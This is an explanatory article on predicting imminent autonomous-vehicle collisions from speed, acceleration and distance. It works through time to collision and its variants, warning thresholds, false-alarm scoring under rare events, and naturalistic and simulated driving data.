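# Predicting imminent collisions of autonomous vehicles from speed, acceleration and distance

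## Forecasting a collision from a vehicle's state

Collision forecasting estimates, moment by moment, whether a road vehicle is about to hit something. It relies mostly on the vehicle's speed and acceleration, its distance from other road users, and how quickly that distance is shrinking. Carmakers use these forecasts in forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to a hazard ahead, and in automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the driver does not. Traffic engineers use the same calculations to count dangerous encounters at a junction, because waiting for enough crashes to happen there can take years. Developers of self-driving software use them to score their programs.

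For example, an ego vehicle (the vehicle whose collisions are being predicted) is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Another vehicle is 40 m ahead in the same lane, measured bumper to bumper, and travelling at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h). The gap shrinks at the closing speed, 20 − 12 = 8 m/s. If neither vehicle changes speed or direction, they will collide after 40 / 8 = 5 seconds. This time, the gap divided by the closing speed, is called the time to collision (TTC) and is the best-known measure in the field.

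### The question and its inputs

This kind of forecast uses the kinematic state, meaning the positions, speeds, headings and accelerations of the ego vehicle and its neighbours at one moment t, to predict whether the ego vehicle will collide within a horizon W, such as the next 2 seconds. It uses no camera images or information about anyone's intentions. *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) labels recorded data in hindsight for a similar forecast. A moment t gets the label 1 if a failure happens at some time t* with 0 ≤ t* − t ≤ W, and the label 0 otherwise. Failures include running a red light and leaving the route as well as collisions. If W = 2 s and both drivers carry on, the two cars above have label 0 at the start and label 1 from the third second, when 16 m are left.

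W should be long enough to allow a response but short enough for the vehicle's current state to help predict a collision. People need 1 to 1.3 seconds on average to respond to an obstacle, so *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) requires at least 1.5 seconds between alert and impact. (A surrogate safety measure is a number computed from ordinary or near-miss traffic that stands in for crash data.) Automatic braking can work with less time. In ten seconds, everyone on the road has time to brake, turn or change their mind several times, so the state at time t determines very little about whether they will collide.

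The ego vehicle's own instruments measure its speed, acceleration, steering angle and yaw rate, which is how fast its heading changes. The gap, the closing speed and the direction from which another road user approaches are relative quantities that depend on perception, so a radar, camera or laser scanner has to detect the other road user and track it over time. In the radar recordings that Jiao and colleagues used, an object could disappear briefly and return under a new number, so they had to rejoin the tracks. They also had to leave out events with a road user behind the car because the radar faced forward. Small measurement errors also matter. If the vehicle ahead is travelling at 12 m/s but is measured at 10 m/s, the five seconds to collision become four; if it is measured at 14 m/s, they become 6.7.

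A driving policy, the software that turns sensor input into a planned path or controls, has more information than the vehicle's kinematic state. It also has a navigation command such as "turn left", a planned path, and an internal representation, meaning the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests whether the internal representation adds anything once a forecaster already has the ego vehicle's state, the command and the planned path. Speed, acceleration and distance should likewise be the baseline for judging any more elaborate forecaster, because they are easy to obtain and available to outsiders.

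### A forecast with an "if" in it

The five seconds hold only if both drivers keep moving as they are. Researchers meeting in Oslo in 1977 included the same condition when they defined a traffic conflict as a situation in which road users risk colliding "if their movements remain unchanged". Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018), in *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, define two road users as being on a collision course if they will crash unless one of them takes evasive action.

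The predicted time to collision depends on whether the vehicles are assumed to keep their current speeds or their current accelerations. At constant speeds, the cars collide after five seconds. If the vehicle ahead is braking at 4 m/s² at the moment of the forecast and continues to brake at that rate, they collide after about 2.9 seconds, even though the starting positions and speeds are the same.

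Now suppose the ego driver looks up when the gap is 16 m, two seconds from contact, and brakes at 3 m/s². Matching the other car's speed takes 2.7 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 10.7 m, so the cars avoid a collision with 5.3 m to spare. The forecast of contact in two seconds was correct for a constant closing speed, but the label for that moment, assigned in hindsight, is 0, and a warning issued then counts as a false alarm. A correct warning is therefore counted as false when the driver brakes in time, even if the driver braked because of the warning.

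Researchers define false alarms in incompatible ways. *Edge-Based Collision Avoidance for Vehicles and Vulnerable Users* (2019) counts an alert as a false positive whenever the two road users do not collide. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) counts a warning as correct if it turned a crash into a near-crash. The same warning followed by the same braking can be an error under the first rule and a success under the second, so comparing false-alarm figures from two papers means little without checking which rule each paper used. Jiao and colleagues count near-crashes as dangers in their own right. That seems the most sensible choice for real traffic, but it requires someone to decide whether braking at 3 m/s² was an emergency or ordinary driving.

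Kaß (2019), in *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving*, attributes disagreements between drivers and conventional warning systems to the information each uses. The systems extrapolate from physical measurements, while drivers also consider what they intend to do next and what they expect others to do. A driver who is about to change lanes, or who can see that the vehicle ahead is turning off, does not feel threatened by a distance of 16 m. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, reserve "false alarm" for a random activation that corresponds to no threat and that the driver cannot interpret. They call an alarm "unnecessary" when the algorithm classifies the situation as hazardous but the driver does not consider it so. The usual scoring formulas do not distinguish between the two.

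### Scoring the forecasts

A forecasting method normally produces a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which that number triggers a warning. TTC can serve as the number, with a warning whenever it falls below the threshold. In an illustrative set of ten moments from ten different drives, three were followed by a collision within 2 seconds. Their TTCs were 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 s; in the 3.5 s case, the vehicle ahead braked hard just after that moment. The seven safe moments had TTCs of 1.5, 2.4, 4.5, 5, 6, 8 and 10 s.

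| Warn when TTC is below | Warnings | Precision (share of warnings that were right) | Recall (share of dangers that got a warning) | False-alarm rate (share of safe moments that triggered a warning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| 2 s | 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 7 |
| 4 s | 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 7 |

A looser threshold catches more dangerous moments but also raises more false alarms. Two measures summarize performance across all thresholds. The ROC-AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly picked dangerous moment is ranked as more dangerous than a randomly picked safe one. Of the 3 × 7 = 21 possible pairs, 18 are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 0.86, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The PR-AUC is the area under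 the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each point where one more dangerous moment is caught, which gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.76. Random guessing would get about 0.3 here, the share of moments that were dangerous, which is why Advani and colleagues interpret this kind of score relative to how common the event is.

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) sets the threshold for a collision warning by comparing expected costs. If p is the probability of a collision from the present state, not warning has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed collision, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Warning has the lower expected cost when p exceeds the false-alarm cost divided by the sum of the two costs. In the paper's example, a missed collision is ten times as bad as a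 false alarm, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

Warning time is the time between the first correct warning and the collision. With a threshold of 3 s, the two cars in the lane trigger a warning after two seconds, at a gap of 24 m, and the warning time is 3 s if nobody reacts. But if the radar briefly loses the vehicle ahead, the warning could drop out and return 1.5 s before impact. Jiao and colleagues would then record 1.5 s, because they count from the last switch from "safe" to "unsafe". Liang and colleagues use the earliest alert inside the window of W seconds, which limits warning time to 2 s in their main set-up. They count a missed event as zero, so one event with a 1.6-second warning and one with none average 0.8 s.

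Recall also depends on the unit of counting. Liang and colleagues report it both by frame, at 20 frames a second, and by event. An alert that starts half a second before a crash covers about a quarter of the dangerous frames in a 2-second window but still detects the event, so its recall is about 25% by frame and 100% by event.

### One dangerous window in a thousand

The ten moments flattered the method, because three in ten were dangerous. Real driving is nothing like that. Cut a stretch of driving into 2-second windows and suppose that one window in 1,000 is dangerous, that recall is 0.8, and that the false-alarm rate is 5%. In 100,000 windows there are 100 dangerous ones, and 80 of them get a warning. Of the 99,900 safe ones, 4,995 get a warning too. The share of warnings that are right is 80 / 5,075, or about 1.6%. In general, with p now standing for the share of dangerous windows,

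precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate).

Better recall hardly improves precision, which would reach only 2.0% even with perfect recall. For half the warnings to be right at a recall of 0.8, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%, or one safe window in 1,250. By the calculation above, a system with a 5% false-alarm rate is worth using only if a missed collision is more than about 62 times as bad as a false alarm. It would also sound about 90 times an hour, so people would switch it off.

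One in 1,000 is also a high estimate. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest naturalistic driving study logged about 34.5 million miles and roughly 2,000 crashes. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is about one crash per million 2-second windows.

Before collision warnings were common in cars, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will mostly raise alarms that no collision would have followed. Data from production cars support this. In *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context* (2022), only nine of 2,034 warnings were rated "crash possible and imminent". A system can instead warn of possible collisions,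 which are more common than actual ones. This raises precision, but only by changing what counts as a correct warning, and drivers still have to put up with alarms that no collision would have followed.

The rarity of dangerous moments also affects which summary measure to trust. Adding nine more copies of every safe moment to the ten above makes 3 in 73 dangerous. The ROC-AUC stays at 0.86, since the share of pairs in the right order has not changed, but the PR-AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.43. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC plots can mislead when safe cases vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Conversely, precision on a test set rich in crashes and near-crashes will be far higher than the same method could reach on the road.

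### Recorded roads and simulated ones

Dangerous examples can come from naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of ordinary people driving instrumented cars in daily life. The study behind the mileage figure above, the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), ran in the United States from 2010 to 2013 with more than 3,500 participants, whose cars carried cameras, radar and motion sensors. Its definitions of crashes and near-crashes, which Jiao and colleagues reproduce, are the usual reference. A crash is any contact with an object, at any speed, that measurably transfers or dissipates kinetic energy, and it includes unplanned departures from the road. A near-crash is an event in which someone had to steer, brake or accelerate rapidly to avoid a crash. SHRP 2 contains about 7,000 near-crashes.

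According to Ali and colleagues, an algorithm first searched the recordings for events to include, using signs such as harsh acceleration and swerving, and people then checked the video. A close pass that neither driver noticed would show no such signs and could easily be missing from the set. Measures that rely on hard braking also have an advantage when scored on these events, because hard braking helped to find them.

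Developers do not have a record of thousands of crashes for driving software, so they test it in two other ways. In open-loop testing, the policy produces a plan from recorded driving, and the developer compares the plan with what the human driver did and checks whether it would have hit anything. The car in the recording never follows the plan. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) shows a typical open-loop collision, in which the planned path continues at the current speed and reaches a stationary car that the human driver had stopped behind. The test cannot show whether the policy would have braked a second later, as the car got closer. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) adds that a low open-loop error is weak evidence that a planner reasons about the scene at all, because the ego vehicle's motion accounts for most of the score.

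In closed-loop testing, the driving software runs inside a simulator that reacts to its actions. Liang and colleagues use Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the simulator CARLA, and take their failures from each policy's own runs. The policy has had every chance to brake or steer away before a collision, so the label no longer depends on guessing what would have happened next. However, the other road users are also simulated, so a forecast that works on their behavior has not yet been tested on real drivers.

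## What speed, distance and acceleration show on their own

A car's own instruments measure its speed and acceleration, and a single distance reading is easier to get than a closing speed, so it is useful to know how well speed, acceleration and distance each predict a collision on their own.

### Speed

Stopping distance is the length of road a vehicle covers between the moment an obstacle comes into view and standstill. During the reaction time t the vehicle carries on at its speed v, and then it brakes at a constant rate b, so

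stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2b).

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 45 m to stop if its reaction time is 1 s and it brakes at 8 m/s², a hard stop on dry asphalt. It covers 20 m before it starts to slow and 25 m while braking. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the two distances are 30 m and 56 m, about 86 m in all. This 50% increase in speed nearly doubles the stopping distance because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

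Higher speed also makes the impact worse, probably by more than most drivers would guess. If a truck is standing 45 m ahead, the car at 20 m/s just manages to stop. The car at 30 m/s travels 30 m during the reaction time, has 15 m left for braking, and hits the truck at √(30² − 2 × 8 × 15) = 25.7 m/s, or about 92 km/h.

Speed determines how much clear road a vehicle needs to stop, but a forecaster needs other information to tell whether the road is clear. A car travelling at 30 m/s on an empty motorway has nothing to hit, while a car travelling at 5 m/s in a car park needs 6.6 m to stop and will hit a child 4 m in front of it unless the driver steers or the child moves.

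Speed becomes more useful once something is known to be ahead. *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context*, the study of warnings from production cars, found that speed, road type, traffic density and the way the car was slowing down all helped to separate the more serious warnings from the less serious ones. The warning system had already picked out a hazard in all of these cases.

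### Distance

A 10 m gap is ample in a slow queue but can be too short at 30 m/s. Suppose the ego driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 2 m/s, the car stops within 2.25 m, so even if the vehicle ahead stopped dead, more than 7 m would remain. At 30 m/s, if the vehicle ahead also brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by 4 m before the ego driver starts braking. The vehicles then close at a constant 8 m/s and collide 0.75 s later.

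Time headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed, which is 5 s in the queue and 0.33 s on the motorway. When both vehicles are travelling at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the headway is also the longest the ego driver can take to react to the vehicle ahead braking and still avoid a collision.

Headway does not account for the speed of the vehicle ahead. Two cars travelling 15 m apart at 30 m/s have a headway of 0.5 s, which is dangerously short, but the gap is not closing. If a vehicle doing 30 m/s is 60 m from a stationary car, its headway is 2 s, which satisfies the usual two-second rule, but stopping takes 86 m, so braking alone can no longer prevent a crash. A short headway means that the ego vehicle would have too little time to respond if the vehicle ahead braked, but it does not show that a collision is already developing, and a long headway does not rule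 one out.

### Acceleration

The ego vehicle's own acceleration usually changes because its driver has already noticed the danger. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, and the vehicle ahead starts braking at 6 m/s². An attentive ego driver brakes hard one second later, at 8 m/s², and stops about 8 m short of the other car. A driver who is reading a phone never brakes, so the ego vehicle shows no deceleration before it hits the car ahead, 2.6 s after that car starts braking. A rule based only on the ego vehicle's acceleration would raise an alarm for the attentive driver and miss the collision.

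Swerving and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, also signal danger only after the driver has reacted. Jerk peaks slightly earlier than deceleration, as the driver presses the brake. The strength of the reaction is also a poor measure of the danger. In *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, McClafferty and Walker (2024) point out that drivers often brake or steer harder than they need to. Their four-level severity scale for near-crashes is therefore based mainly on relative speed, time to collision and the type of conflict, with some room for the rater's judgment.

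Another road user's acceleration can be a much earlier sign. When the vehicle ahead begins to brake, the gap is still 20 m, the closing speed is still zero and the headway is still 1 s. Only that vehicle's deceleration has changed, a full second before the attentive driver responds. Similarly, a car pulling out of a side road begins to accelerate while its speed is still close to zero.

The other vehicle's acceleration is hard to measure because a radar or camera system has to calculate it from successive speed readings, which magnifies small errors. If two readings half a second apart are each wrong by 0.5 m/s in opposite directions, the estimated acceleration is wrong by 2 m/s², as much as the deceleration in gentle braking. Brake lights are more dependable, but they show only that the driver is braking, not how hard.

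### Thresholds tried on real driving

Naturalistic driving studies have tested simple thresholds on a large scale, because researchers use them to search the recordings for crashes and near-crashes. They call each moment when a quantity passes its threshold a trigger, then check the video to see how many triggers were crashes or near-crashes.

*Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (Sudweeks, 2015) reports results from the 100-Car Study, an American forerunner of SHRP 2. About 20 thresholds produced more than 120,000 triggers, of which about 11,500 were real. Those belonged to 9,123 events: 68 crashes, 760 near-crashes and 8,295 milder incidents. Hard braking or acceleration gave about two false triggers for every real one, and a short time to collision with something ahead gave five. Sudden steering, detected from yaw rate, gave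 51, but one vehicle produced about 65,000 of the roughly 85,000 yaw triggers. If nearly all of that vehicle's triggers were false, the ratio for the other cars was closer to 12.

Hard braking or acceleration was the most precise of these three triggers, but it played a part in only about 40% of the events. A third of the events were detected only by a short time to collision ahead. Another 17% were detected only by yaw rate, so dropping that noisy trigger would have missed them.

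Sudweeks tried to improve the yaw trigger by training a classifier to recognize the shape of the yaw-rate curve in real events. It kept 92% of the crashes and 81% of the near-crashes while discarding 42% of the false triggers. That helps the analysts, but the sample contained only 5 crashes and 51 near-crashes against 10,330 false triggers. After filtering, about 130 false triggers would remain for each crash or near-crash.

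SHRP 2 used stricter thresholds and covered far more driving. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports a search of 5.5 million trip files. Acceleration thresholds are in g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²).

| Trigger | Condition | Crashes | Near-crashes | Milder conflicts | Share of triggers that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
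| Braking | 0.65 g or more | 626 | 3,950 | 4,680 | 22% |
| Freeway braking | 0.3 g or more, on a freeway | 28 | 1,500 | 2,746 | 8% |
| Anti-lock brakes | System activates | 456 | 1,462 | 2,549 | 4% |
| Yaw rate | From 8°/s one way to 8°/s the other within 0.75 s, at 13.4 m/s or more | 25 | 61 | 48 | 3% |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.75 g or more for 0.2 s | 218 | 71 | 48 | 2% |
| Speeding up | 0.5 g or more | 241 | 41 | 25 | 2% |
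| Evasive steering | Sideways acceleration changing by over 1 g per second for 0.8 s, at 5 m/s or more | 384 | 56 | 42 | 1% |

Hard braking did best by a wide margin. About 22% of its triggers were real, which implies about 42,000 triggers in total. Half of the real ones were milder conflicts, in which someone had to take evasive action but not rapidly, so only about 11% of the braking triggers were crashes or near-crashes. For the looser freeway threshold, the figure is about 3%. These figures count triggers rather than separate events, since the braking row alone has more near-crashes than the 2,705 in the database at the time.

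The last three rows have far more crashes than near-crashes, probably because these triggers were responding to the jolt of the impact itself. Few cars can speed up at 0.5 g, and 637 of the 1,549 crashes found were low-risk tire strikes, such as clipping a curb in a tight turn. A trigger that responds to the impact can help find a crash in a recording but can't predict it.

Nobody knows how many real events the thresholds missed, because nobody watched all 34.5 million miles. Analysts reviewed the most violent triggers first and looked at parts of about 6.7% of the trip files. Hankey and colleagues correctly expected many more near-crashes than crashes to remain undiscovered. *ScVLM* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses 6,782 near-crashes from the same recordings, two and a half times the 2016 number. Some of the added events probably came from triggers that analysts had not reached by 2016,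 so the increase does not measure how many events stayed below every threshold.

The data appear to miss many conflicts with a vehicle behind. Every conflict between a car and the one following it involves both positions, so the study's participants should have been in each about equally often, but Shi and colleagues list 3,165 conflicts with a vehicle ahead and 181 with a vehicle behind. When the driver behind brakes hard to avoid the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle's own speed and acceleration need not change. Wiegand, Hanowski and colleagues (2008) noted the same problem in *Fatigue Analyses From 16 months of naturalistic commercial motor vehicle driving data*, where the sensors on their 46 instrumented trucks would not ordinarily detect a vehicle closing fast from behind. A car with a rear-facing sensor can detect such conflicts. The 100-Car Study's trigger for time to collision to the rear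 gave only about two false triggers for each real one. Near misses from the side are even harder to detect. Hankey and colleagues note that the only record of some might come from the button participants could press to report an incident.

Researchers also disagree about where to set the thresholds. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* (2025) notes that different definitions produce different numbers of near-crashes from the same recordings. One rule it lists starts at a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², which is less than a quarter of the SHRP 2 value and well within ordinary braking for a traffic light. *Investigating the Significant Individual Historical Factors of Driving Risk* (2020) counts a near-crash whenever the headway falls below 0.6 s, the deceleration exceeds 0.4 m/s² or the brake pressure passes a set level. The first condition would count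 the two cars driving 15 m apart at 30 m/s as being in a near-crash for the whole hour, though nobody had to avoid anything. The second would count a car that took 50 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so the intended unit may have been g.

There may be no single right threshold. *Risky Driving Behavior Recognition Based on Vehicle Trajectory* (2021) observes that thresholds tend to work well on data similar to the data they came from and may fail in other traffic. *Decision-adjusted driver risk predictive models using kinematics information* (2021) used SHRP 2 data to identify the riskiest 1% to 20% of drivers, and the best acceleration thresholds depended on how many drivers the user wanted to identify. Adding driving behavior to the other predictors improved precision by 6.3% to 26.1%. Hard braking over many trips therefore helps predict a driver's risk, which is much easier to predict than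 a crash in the next two seconds.

More recent work replaces the thresholds with models that analyze video. Shi and colleagues trained several to sort clips into crashes, tire strikes, near-crashes and normal driving, and the best classified 91.7% correctly. Its accuracy was 78.7% when averaged over the four classes with equal weight, so that the rare ones count as much as normal driving. About half the clips showed an event, a far higher share than on the road. Each event clip also ran from 2.5 seconds before the critical moment to 2.5 seconds after it, so it included the outcome. The model could save analysts a lot of viewing, but these scores don't measure how well it would predict a crash.

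### Which features mark a dangerous scenario in simulation

*Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) uses simulated tests of automated vehicles to find which quantities are associated with danger. It describes each scenario in one test suite by 61 features. Seven cover the automated vehicle's starting state, including its speed, acceleration, braking and steering. Another 43 cover the other road users, such as the distance and speed of the nearest one, and the rest describe the road, the traffic and the weather. A scenario counted as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, nearly did, or drifted from the center of its lane.

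Neelofar and Aleti's method, Instance Space Analysis, first selects the features that most affect the outcome. It then places every scenario on a two-dimensional map, with safe scenarios toward one end and unsafe ones toward the other. Empty areas on the map correspond to combinations that nobody has tested. Neelofar and Aleti also trained classifiers on the selected features to predict a scenario's outcome without running it. Time to collision could not be an input, because computing it requires running the scenario. The classifiers had significantly higher precision and recall with the selected features than with features picked at random.

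That is an easy baseline to beat, since a random pick from this list will often include the fog level or the size of the slowest obstacle. A comparison with the ego vehicle's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle alone would have been more informative. The prediction also covers a whole scenario from its starting conditions and is specific to the software under test, because one driving policy may crash from a starting distance that another handles safely.

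Which features are useful also depends on the kind of failure. The second test suite in the same study checks whether a vehicle can stay in its lane, and its 15 features all describe the shape of the road: the number of turns, their sharpness and the road's length. There are no other road users, so there is no gap or headway to measure, and a vehicle can fail the test without approaching anything.

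## Time to collision

Speed and distance are poor predictors on their own, but dividing the gap between two vehicles by their closing speed gives a time. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed this time as the unit for measuring how dangerous a traffic event was, in order to detect near misses objectively. *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic* (Antonsson, 2024) quotes the original definition of time to collision (TTC) as the time two vehicles need to collide "if they continue at their present speeds and on the same path". *Time to collision (TTC)* (FAME, 2025), an entry in a European glossary for automated driving, gives a similar definition that also assumes unchanged speeds and takes the road users' paths into account. In the running example, a car at 20 m/s is 40 m behind one at 12 m/s in the same lane, so TTC is 40 / 8 = 5 s.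 If the closing speed is zero or negative, the vehicles never meet at their present speeds, and TTC is infinite. Vehicles on crossing paths need a two-dimensional version, because they can miss each other even while the distance between them shrinks.

### One number for a whole encounter

TTC changes during an encounter, so anyone comparing encounters has to pick one value for each. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong describe two ways of doing this in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*. Hayward plotted TTC over time, saw it fall and then rise again after someone took evasive action, and used the minimum. The Swedish traffic conflict technique uses the TTC at the instant a road user starts evasive action.

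The two values can differ a lot. Suppose again that the ego driver starts braking at 3 m/s² when the gap is 16 m and TTC is 2.0 s. TTC falls to 1.9 s over the next 0.8 s, rises to 3.0 s two seconds after braking began, and becomes infinite once the speeds match. Braking at 2.2 m/s² would also avoid the collision, but with 1.5 m to spare instead of 5.3 m. The Swedish value would still be 2.0 s, while the minimum would drop to 1.15 s. The Swedish value depends only on how late the driver started to react, while the minimum also depends on how effective the reaction was.

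Neither value indicates how severe the collision would have been. Antonsson, whose company sells a competing measure, cites van der Horst's warning that although severe conflicts have a low minimum TTC, many conflicts with a low minimum are not severe. If the vehicles collide, the minimum is zero whether they bump in a car park or crash at 70 mph.

### Inverse time to collision

People who build statistical models often use the inverse of TTC, the closing speed divided by the gap. In the running example it is 8 / 40 = 0.2 per second. Higher values mean more danger, zero means a steady gap, and negative values mean a growing one.

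The main advantage of the inverse is that it changes smoothly when the closing speed passes through zero. If the vehicle 40 m ahead goes from 0.1 m/s slower than the ego vehicle to 0.1 m/s faster, the time to collision jumps from 400 s to −400 s, although the situation has barely changed. The inverse only moves from 0.0025 s⁻¹ to −0.0025 s⁻¹. The inverse also spreads out short times, where differences matter most, and compresses long ones. Times of 1 s and 2 s become 1.0 s⁻¹ and 0.5 s⁻¹, while 20 s and 40 s, a difference that hardly affects safety, become 0.05 s⁻¹ and 0.025 s⁻¹.

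Inverse TTC is also easier to average. *AI²-Active Safety* (Wu, Li et al., 2025) predicts several possible paths for each surrounding vehicle, with a probability for each, and expresses the collision risk as a distribution of inverse TTC. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the vehicle ahead holds its speed (TTC 5 s), a 30% chance that it speeds up, avoiding a collision (infinite TTC), and a 20% chance that it brakes (TTC 2.9 s). The average TTC is infinite because of the second case, but the average inverse TTC is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.34, or about 0.17 per second.

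A camera can measure the inverse of the time to collision (TTC) even when the distance and size of the vehicle ahead are unknown. The vehicle's image grows as the distance shrinks, and the growth rate divided by the image size equals the closing speed divided by the distance from the camera. An image 60 pixels wide and growing by 12 pixels a second gives an inverse TTC of 0.2 per second, or a TTC of 5 s.

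### Adding acceleration

Constant-speed TTC leaves out braking that is already under way. Modified TTC includes it by assuming that both vehicles keep their current accelerations. Let Δv be the closing speed and Δa the ego vehicle's acceleration minus that of the vehicle ahead. The vehicles touch at the first time t that satisfies

gap = Δv·t + ½·Δa·t²,

which gives

t = (−Δv + √(Δv² + 2·Δa·gap)) / Δa.

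If the vehicle ahead brakes at 4 m/s² and the ego vehicle holds its speed, Δa = 0 − (−4) = 4 m/s² and t = (−8 + √384) / 4 = 2.9 s, instead of 5 s.

If the number under the root is negative, the vehicles never touch. For example, when the ego driver brakes at 3 m/s² with 16 m left, the number is 64 − 96 = −32, so modified TTC avoids the false alarm that constant-speed TTC can raise in this case.

The formula can give the wrong time if a vehicle stops before the collision. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 80 m away and brakes from 12 m/s at 6 m/s². It stops after two seconds, having covered 12 m, and the ego vehicle, travelling at 20 m/s, reaches it after 92 / 20 = 4.6 s. The formula gives 4.0 s because it keeps applying the deceleration after the vehicle has stopped, as if the vehicle were reversing. A program therefore has to check whether either vehicle stops before the collision and, if so,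 continue the calculation with that vehicle standing still.

A bigger weakness is that modified TTC depends on the measured acceleration, which can easily be wrong by 2 m/s². In the running example with both vehicles at constant speed, the correct answer is 5 s. If the forecaster wrongly measures the vehicle ahead as braking at 2 m/s², the forecast drops to 3.5 s. If it wrongly measures that vehicle as speeding up at 2 m/s², it forecasts no collision. Modified TTC is the better forecast when the braking is real and the measurement is good, but can easily be the worse one otherwise.

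### Tailgating

Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 10 m. Their TTC is infinite and their inverse TTC is zero, as if they were a kilometer apart. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later, the gap shrinks by 3 m during that second. The remaining 7 m closes at a constant 6 m/s, so the cars touch about 2.2 s after the car ahead starts braking.

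| Time since braking began | Gap | Closing speed | TTC | Modified TTC | Time actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m | 0 m/s | infinite | 1.8 s | 2.2 s |
| 0.25 s | 9.8 m | 1.5 m/s | 6.5 s | 1.6 s | 1.9 s |
| 0.5 s | 9.3 m | 3 m/s | 3.1 s | 1.3 s | 1.7 s |
| 0.75 s | 8.3 m | 4.5 m/s | 1.8 s | 1.1 s | 1.4 s |
| 1 s (driver behind starts braking) | 7 m | 6 m/s | 1.2 s | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |

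A warning set at a TTC of 3 s would sound half a second after the braking began, only about 1.7 s before the collision. Modified TTC is finite as soon as the car ahead brakes. It is slightly too short during the first second because it assumes that the driver behind will never brake, but an underestimate is the safer error.

Before the braking, though, modified TTC is infinite as well, so a warning system needs a rule for time headway alongside TTC.

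### Errors in the closing speed

An error in the closing speed matters most when the closing speed is small. At a gap of 40 m and a true closing speed of 8 m/s, an error of 1 m/s either way gives a TTC between 4.4 and 5.7 s, which would rarely change what a driver or a braking system should do. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the true TTC is 20 s, and the same error gives a TTC between 13 and 40 s.

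That spread is harmless at 40 m, because even a TTC of 13 s needs no warning, but it matters in a queue. If the gap is 3 m and the closing speed is 2 m/s, TTC is 1.5 s, but an error of 1 m/s can put it anywhere from 1 to 3 s, and a warning with a threshold in that range will flicker on and off. Inverse TTC is steadier in one respect. An error of 1 m/s changes it by 1 divided by the gap, which at 40 m is 0.025 per second whether the vehicles are closing at 8 m/s or 2 m/s.

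Radar measures closing speed directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected signal. A video tracking system has to calculate it from successive positions, which magnifies small errors. If two readings of the gap taken a tenth of a second apart are each wrong by 10 cm in opposite directions, the closing speed is wrong by 2 m/s. Averaging over more readings reduces the error but delays the warning.

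In *HERMES*, a study of conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, Islam and Das (2026) warn that small position errors can alter TTC substantially. They cite a comparison in which TTC from automatic video tracking was generally less robust than post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Using the minimum TTC of an encounter makes the problem worse because one bad reading can determine the result. A low percentile, such as the 15th, is less sensitive to such errors.

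*Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* tested six measures, including TTC, on recordings of ordinary driving, comparing their accuracy, timeliness, robustness and the computation required. TTC needed the least computation but did poorly on timeliness and robustness. None of the six did well on everything, and the most robust one took the longest to compute.

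### Time spent below a threshold

The minimum TTC of a drive doesn't show whether the ego vehicle was close to a collision for a tenth of a second or for ten seconds. Two other measures account for this duration. Time exposed time to collision (TET) is the total time during which TTC is below a chosen threshold. Time integrated time to collision (TIT) adds up the difference between the threshold and TTC over that time, so it also accounts for how far TTC falls below the threshold.

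If nobody reacts in the running example, TTC falls steadily from 3 s to zero over the last three seconds. With a threshold of 3 s, TET is then 3 s and TIT is ½ × 3 × 3 = 4.5 s². If the ego driver instead brakes at 3 m/s² when TTC reaches 2 s, TTC spends one second falling from 3 s to 2 s and another two seconds below 3 s before the braking brings it back up. TET is again 3 s, as in the crash, but TIT is only about 2.4 s². A car that spent three seconds at a steady TTC of 2.9 s would also have a TET of 3 s, but a TIT of 0.3 s². TIT is therefore more informative than TET.

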